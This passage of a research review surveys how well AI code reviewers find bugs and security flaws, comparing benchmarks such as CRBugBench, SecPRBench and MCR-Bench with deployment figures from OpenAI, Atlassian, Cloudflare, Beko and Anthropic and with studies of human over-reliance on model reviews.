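|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent improves the review | +1.4 | +3.0 | 2.1 times |
| Merging three reviews by the same model | +2.4 | +4.6 | 3.6 times |
| Merging five reviews by the same model | +4.7 | +4.6 | 5.5 times |
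| Merging three reviews by different models | +1.2 | +3.8 | 3.5 times |
| A lead agent assigns parts of the work to others | −3.7 | +6.0 | 3.6 times |

None of them beat the broader prompt on average. Merging reviews by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also worked no better than merging three reviews by Sol alone, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that mixing models improves reviews. The agent that merged the reviews may have dropped findings that only one model had made, which would lose the main advantage of mixing them.

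Copilot CLI found more bugs than Claude Code when both coding tools ran the same models. In Claude Code, Opus 5 started an average of nine extra agents per review, which raised the cost sharply.

### Security flaws

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a similar test for security. It contains 265 vulnerabilities from nine widely used projects, such as the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The reviewer gets the original change, its message and the repository, and looks for security problems.

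This team did not trust SZZ either. An agent traced each flaw to a candidate change, and the researchers then tried to confirm that the change had introduced the flaw by running an input that triggers it on three versions of the program. The flaw had to be absent before the change, present after it, and absent again after the repair. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

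Claude Opus 5.5 judges the findings and credits one only if it explains the cause of the flaw, including what triggers it and which safeguard is missing. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported a memory leak, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. Programmers usually fix a leak by freeing the memory, but here the program was using memory it had already freed.

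The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol (76.2%), GLM 5.3 (74.7%) and Opus 5.5 (74.0%) were not significantly worse. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Progress between generations was again fast. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, while the older model had found only 4 that GPT-6 Sol missed.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but it described a different problem. CRBugBench shows much the same pattern. Both results suggest that the diff leads models to the right file in most cases, and that they now fail mainly at identifying the flaw.

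SecPRBench also shows why checking a finding's location isn't enough. The models reviewed a repaired version of each change as well. If any finding in the right file had counted as a detection, 74.9% of these reviews would have been credited with finding a flaw that was no longer there.

Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one flaw should have been missed by all eight, but 23 were. Some of these flaws may be hard for any reviewer, and the answer key may be too strict for a few.

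Specialised security tools had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. A review system from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's result from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost. Much of that gain came from reporting more findings, as with Opus 5 in CRBugBench. The system reported 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, and its first finding does not appear to have been right more often.

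### Reviewers without tools

CR-Bench-v2, introduced earlier for its result on Gemini Code Assist, has less favourable results. Pereira and colleagues traced its defects, all from SWE-bench, to the PRs that introduced them, and gave four models each PR's title, description and diff. The models could not open other files or run code. In one setup they reviewed each PR once, and in another they also reread their review and looked for bugs they had missed.

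The best results were 33.7% for GPT-5-mini and 33.0% for GPT-5.2, both with the second look. Some of the defects may have been impossible to find from the diff. The researchers used a model to filter out defects that a reviewer could not have detected, but it was mainly instructed to separate bug fixes from other changes, so a bug that nobody could recognise from the diff can still pass the filter.

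In March 2026, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs produces more noise. The November version, with more models and three judges, revised that conclusion. The second look raised both the share of defects found and the share of useful comments for all four models, though GPT-5.2's gain in defects found was small enough to be due to chance.

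These percentages depend more on the judges than CRBugBench's do. The three judges agreed on which reviewers were better but gave them different scores. One judge matched the majority of three human experts on only 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

### Reviews that take several rounds

The tests so far cover only one round of review. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows PRs through several rounds with MCR-Bench. The benchmark has 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds per PR. In each round, the model has to list the defects and mark each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

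Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score at 0.55, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 63%. It also assigned the right status to 80% of the defects it identified, compared with 44% for Qwen3 Max. Most models got worse in later rounds. Haiku's F1 fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.53 in the sixth, although scores for the last few rounds vary too much to show a clear trend.

The most common cause of false alarms (32.5%) was reporting an already fixed defect as new. Among the misses, 25.1% were unfixed defects that the model stopped mentioning, and another 15.2% were partial fixes that it accepted as complete. A team that reruns its reviewer after every revision should expect these mistakes, but a script that keeps an up-to-date record of earlier findings might prevent some of them.

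MCR-Bench barely tests whether models can find bugs that humans miss. Its answer key contains only problems that human reviewers raised, and the researchers removed PRs that turned out to have introduced a bug. Many of the defects are minor. About 19% concern names, comments and other wording, and only 13% concern logic. The model also receives the earlier review discussion, so if a reviewer has already described a defect that is still open, that comment should be in the model's input.

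### Why the totals differ

The headline results range from a third to more than three quarters, but they measure different things:

| Test | Known bugs | Reviewer | What counts as a hit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | Half caught by human reviewers, half missed | Agent with tools | A match in the top five findings | 71.9% |
| SecPRBench | Vulnerabilities missed before merging | Agent with tools | Any finding that explains the cause | 78.1% |
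| CR-Bench-v2 | Python defects missed before merging | Model with the diff only | Any comment about the defect | 33.7% |
| MCR-Bench | Problems raised by human reviewers | Model with the diff and discussion | A match with a listed defect | F1 of 0.55 |

The models differ too. CR-Bench-v2 and MCR-Bench used models from late 2025 and early 2026, while SecPRBench included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. A few models took part in two of the tests, which allows a rough comparison:

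| Model | Result in CRBugBench | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4% of bugs humans missed | 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.2% of bugs humans missed | 59.2% in SecPRBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.0% of bugs humans missed | 55.8% in SecPRBench |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% of bugs humans caught | Recall of 63.0% in MCR-Bench |

GPT-5-mini found about a third of the missed bugs in both tests, although it had tools only in CRBugBench. Much of the gap between CR-Bench-v2's third and CRBugBench's 71.9% therefore probably comes from CR-Bench-v2 using weaker models and only bugs that humans had missed. Tools may still help, because CR-Bench-v2 had other advantages that may have made up for their absence: the model got a second look, every comment counted instead of only the top five, and a comment that merely related to the defect could be a hit.

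Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better in SecPRBench despite its stricter scoring. Instructions to look for security problems narrowed the search, and every finding counted. Severe bugs were also easier to find in CRBugBench. In SecPRBench, the eight models found an average of 73.1% of the memory errors but only 51.5% of the logic errors. Haiku's higher recall in MCR-Bench is probably due to the discussion in its input.

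### False alarms and undiscovered bugs

Every scored change in CRBugBench, SecPRBench and CR-Bench-v2 contains a known bug, so none of them measures how often a reviewer flags correct code. Reporting more findings can raise a reviewer's score but not lower it, up to the number of findings the test counts. Opus 5 reported 6.3 problems per PR in CRBugBench, but the judges looked for only one bug. The other findings may be real bugs, trivia or mistakes.

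This matters more in everyday use, where most changes have no serious bug. Suppose 10 of a team's next 100 PRs each contain one. At its average rate on CRBugBench, Opus 5 would find about 7 of them. If it reported as many findings per PR on the other 90, the developers would have to read about 630 findings to get those 7 and anything else worth fixing.

SecPRBench's repaired versions don't fill this gap. The judge credits a finding only if the flaw is still in the code, so no model received credit for finding a flaw in the repaired versions. A model that wrongly reported the old flaw would also get no credit, so these zero scores don't measure false alarms. Opus 5.5 reported at least one problem in 85.3% of the repaired versions. Some of these reports may be right, because a repaired change can still contain other flaws.

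Tests with matched pairs of correct and faulty programs can measure false alarms. In one such test, Farrag found that newer models rejected few correct programs. But those programs are short, and results vary widely. Farrag cites a study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, so a test with only faulty designs would have made nearly all the models look excellent. But the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

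Known-bug tests also leave out the bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which may be of a kind that models miss as well.

Test results may also reflect what a model learned about the project in training, which removing the repository's later history does not erase. SecPRBench compared five models' performance on flaws fixed before and after their training cutoffs. Four did 7 to 10 points worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better, but every difference could be due to chance. Planted-error experiments avoid this problem by using new bugs, but those bugs are less realistic.

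### From human-written to model-written code

People probably wrote most of the code in these tests. CRBugBench includes changes from as far back as 2015 and leaves out projects started after 2025. MCR-Bench keeps only discussions between humans. None of the tests reports separate results for changes written by models or has a model review its own code.

These results may differ for code written by agents. Trębacz and colleagues found lower recall on Codex's code than on code written by people. If agents also produce larger changes, detection rates should be lower for that reason alone, based on CRBugBench's figures on PR size.

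Model-written code may not be a single category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents with those by people in real projects. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. A reviewer's results on one agent's code may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another's.

Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build their own version of CRBugBench from their project's history. A team that records which model wrote each change could likewise trace later bug fixes to the PRs that introduced the bugs, rerun its reviewer on those PRs, and compare the results for each model's code.

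## Model review in working teams

A benchmark comes with a list of known bugs, but a working team doesn't know which bugs its pull requests contain. Companies that use a model reviewer therefore measure what they can observe, such as how often a comment leads to a change, how long pull requests stay open and how much human reviewers write.

### OpenAI's figures

Many deployments report the share of a reviewer's comments that led the author to change the code. A reviewer that everyone ignores is no use, but this share is not the same as precision. Renaming a variable counts as much as fixing a bug. A developer may also accept a wrong comment because editing the line is quicker than arguing, or put off acting on a correct one. The figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

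Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's own figures in December 2025. By that October, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 PRs a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. At OpenAI, 52.7% of its comments led to a code change. In the comparison described earlier, it commented on 36% of PRs written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written PRs.

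The seven-point gap could mean that Codex reviews its own work less well, for instance by raising more false alarms. It could also come from differences in the code. The tasks may differ, and if Codex has already fixed the obvious bugs, more of the comments will be debatable.

Another difference is that the person responsible for a Codex PR didn't write the code, so they may find it harder to judge a comment, or may discard the PR and ask for a new attempt. But they can easily hand the comment back to Codex, which would raise the rate.

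The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They are also poor evidence on whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, the main worry about self-review, because an overlooked mistake produces no comment to accept or reject. The lower recall on Codex's code in OpenAI's controlled test is more relevant. A team could learn more by having another company's model review both kinds of PR. If its comments showed the same gap, the likely cause would be the code or the authors.

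### Four other deployments

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at Atlassian, which makes software for teams. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI reviewer at Beko, a home appliance company. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) covers a month of reviews at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Anthropic gave figures for its own engineers when it launched its hosted reviewer in March 2026.

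| Organisation | Models | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 repositories in about a year | 38.7% of comments led to a change, compared with 44.45% of human comments |
| Beko | GPT-4 | 4,335 PRs, of which 1,568 had a model review | Authors marked 73.8% of comments as resolved |
| Cloudflare | Mainly Claude and GPT models from early 2026 | 131,246 reviews of 48,095 PRs in 30 days | Developers overrode the reviewer on 0.6% of PRs |
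| Anthropic | Claude | Nearly every PR at the company | PRs with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% |

The Atlassian, Cloudflare and Anthropic figures come from the companies themselves. University researchers interpreted the Beko results, although several of their co-authors worked for Beko.

Beko's 73.8% is not comparable with Atlassian's 38.7%. Atlassian counted a comment if engineers changed the lines it referred to in the next commit (a saved set of edits). Beko required code authors to label every comment before merging. They marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits after review comments. One commit can address several comments, but the researchers acknowledge that some code authors may have chosen "Resolved" regardless of what they did.

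Atlassian's comparison with human comments covers less than a week in July 2025. The company also filtered the model's comments before posting them, using a small model trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments and whether each had led to a change. Atlassian therefore selected comments for the same outcome it then measured. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it may favour comments that are easy to act on over those that matter most.

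Cloudflare's reviewer can approve or block a PR, unlike Anthropic's, which does neither. Developers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so 288 times. The low rate suggests that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, partly because it is designed to block a PR for a critical finding but not for a single warning. Cloudflare doesn't report how many PRs the reviewer blocked, so the share of blocks that developers overrode is unknown.

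The reviewer produced 159,103 findings. In the published breakdown, about 5% are critical and 55% are suggestions. The total may count some problems more than once, because the average pull request went through 2.7 reviews and the reviewer has to repeat any finding that is still open.

The share of Anthropic's PRs that get review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show that fewer bugs get through. The model reviewer found something in 84% of PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, compared with $1.19 at Cloudflare.

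Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the model's review findings as incorrect. This figure excludes any wrong findings that developers ignored without marking, so the real share could be much higher.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' replies to the CodeRabbit reviewer in 239 public projects, up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to and accepted 36.4%, while the rest led to discussion. These figures may understate acceptance, because only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and a developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without answering.

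A reviewer with a low acceptance rate can still make many useful comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 53.7% of human reviewers' code suggestions about defects, but only 16.7% of AI agents' suggestions. People made 616 such suggestions and agents made 33,019, so the projects adopted about 330 from people and 5,500 from agents. They also had to deal with about 27,500 agent suggestions that they didn't adopt.

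Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) analysed 16 review tools in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* and found that comments led to changes more often when they were short, included code or came from a manually requested review. A developer who asks for a review is presumably more willing to act on it.

### Time and workload

At Atlassian, pull requests with model comments took a median of 14.35 hours to merge, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. They also received fewer human comments on average (2.87 against 4.45). The two groups may have contained different kinds of work. A second analysis found that merge times and human comments both fell significantly after the company introduced the reviewer widely, though other changes at the time could have contributed.

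Human comments may have dropped because the model saved people effort, or because people examined the code less closely. If the model had made the same points first, its comments should resemble human ones. But in a separate test on 1,468 past PRs, only 7% had a model comment that matched a human one in location and meaning.

At Beko, by contrast, the average PR took longer to close after the model reviewer was introduced, rising from 5 hours and 52 minutes to 8 hours and 20 minutes, perhaps because authors had more comments to deal with. Closing times fell by about half in one of the three projects but rose in the other two. The number of human comments didn't change significantly overall.

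An AI reviewer can speed up merging without reducing maintainers' workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its release in 2025. Pull requests written by people merged faster, but the projects also received more pull requests overall, so maintainers had more to review. Those from automated accounts, mostly simple rule-based bots, took longer to merge.

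A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI review and finding it easier to keep up with reviews. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) analyzed 1.02 million pull requests and linked review agents to faster decisions in some cases, but not to better reviews.

### An experiment with expert developers

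Deployment figures can't show what the same reviewers would have found without the model. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this directly with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers reviewed short Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They worked in one of three ways:

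- without a model review
- starting from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4
- starting from a complete review, which listed every planted problem and which the researchers presented as a model's work

The final reviews, 24 for each arrangement, compared as follows:

| | No model review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
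| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more problems, but not more of the ones planted in the code. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as more severe than ChatGPT's additional findings (2.2 against 1.6 on a three-point scale). Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, so a higher severity rating doesn't necessarily mean a problem was dangerous.

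The model reviews didn't save time either, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even the complete review didn't help, probably because developers still had to read and check each comment. The value rule described earlier includes this checking effort.

The developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had reported, and concentrated on the lines it had commented on. A simple formula shows how much this may have cost them. If the model finds a share m of the problems and the person finds a share h of the rest, then

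share found = m + (1 − m) × h

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, the total would have been 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%. The actual total was 50%, which implies that they found only about 14% of the rest. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and assumes that the remaining problems were no harder to find than the others.

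The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect some effects. It also used GPT-4, now a very old model, with a one-sentence prompt. If a current model found 72% of the problems and the developer still found only 14% of the rest, the total would be about 76%, well above what developers found alone. A better model could make its reviews worthwhile even if they distracted people just as much.

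Newer experiments with people have mostly addressed other questions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) had 32 participants review code that was either labeled as written by a language model or unlabeled, so it tested how people treat a model's code, not its reviews. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment when they cautioned against trusting model reviews too much. Researchers have done little to test how a current model's review affects an expert's own search for bugs.

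### Over-reliance on clean reviews

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people who use automated advice may follow it when it's wrong, or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A review that reports no problems makes the second mistake more likely. One Beko developer worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

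OpenAI has seen signs of this among its users. In a talk, Trębacz said people were starting to rely on the reviewer for verification and might take a thumbs-up to mean code was safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors how many problems get past the reviewer, and Trębacz said this was not yet a prominent issue.

A clean review is especially weak evidence that code is free of the problems the reviewer is bad at finding. Cloudflare says its AI reviewer isn't a replacement for human review and regularly struggles with three kinds of problem. It often lacks the background to judge whether a change suits the system's design, can't check that every other service will still work, and misses bugs that depend on exact timing. A person with little time to check the code after a clean review could start with these.

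*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes human review becoming thinner at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged PRs per engineer. The number of PRs per reviewer doubled, and automated reviews soon covered more PRs than human reviews did. People increasingly approved PRs without leaving a comment, perhaps because they trusted the automated review or were too busy to write more. In the LeadDev survey, most respondents said that people still review AI-generated code, but an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read it.

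*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' online discussions, suggests that people become good at reviewing through practice, so handing the work to models could, over time, weaken the skill needed to check them. This is plausible, but the discussions don't measure anyone's skill.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see a tool's advice reduces over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the model's review only after they have finished their own. This keeps their search independent, but it means the model can't save them time.

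### Defects that reach users

None of the four deployments in the table has a reported count of bugs found after merging. The closest data to such a count come from He and colleagues, who studied 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The rates of reverts (merged changes that someone later undid) and later fixes stayed flat even as automated review overtook human review.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model reviewers caught what people had stopped catching. The models that wrote the code also improved during the study, and there was no comparable group without automated review. Reverts and fixes reflect only the problems that someone noticed. A flat rate also means more failures in total as the number of PRs grows. At the same rate, a team that reverts 2 of 100 PRs a month would revert 4 of 200.

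OpenAI gives no number for the drop in later bug fixes mentioned earlier, and the drop could have other causes.

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a test at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The company reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. It then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. All of these pull requests had passed their original review.

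This is direct evidence that a model can spot serious problems that human reviewers missed, though it comes from a customer story by OpenAI, which sells Codex. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which made relevant comments easier to recognise. A busy developer might have dismissed them before the incident. OpenAI also doesn't report how many irrelevant comments the model made. A stricter test would mix these PRs with harmless ones and ask engineers who didn't know the outcomes which comments they would act on.
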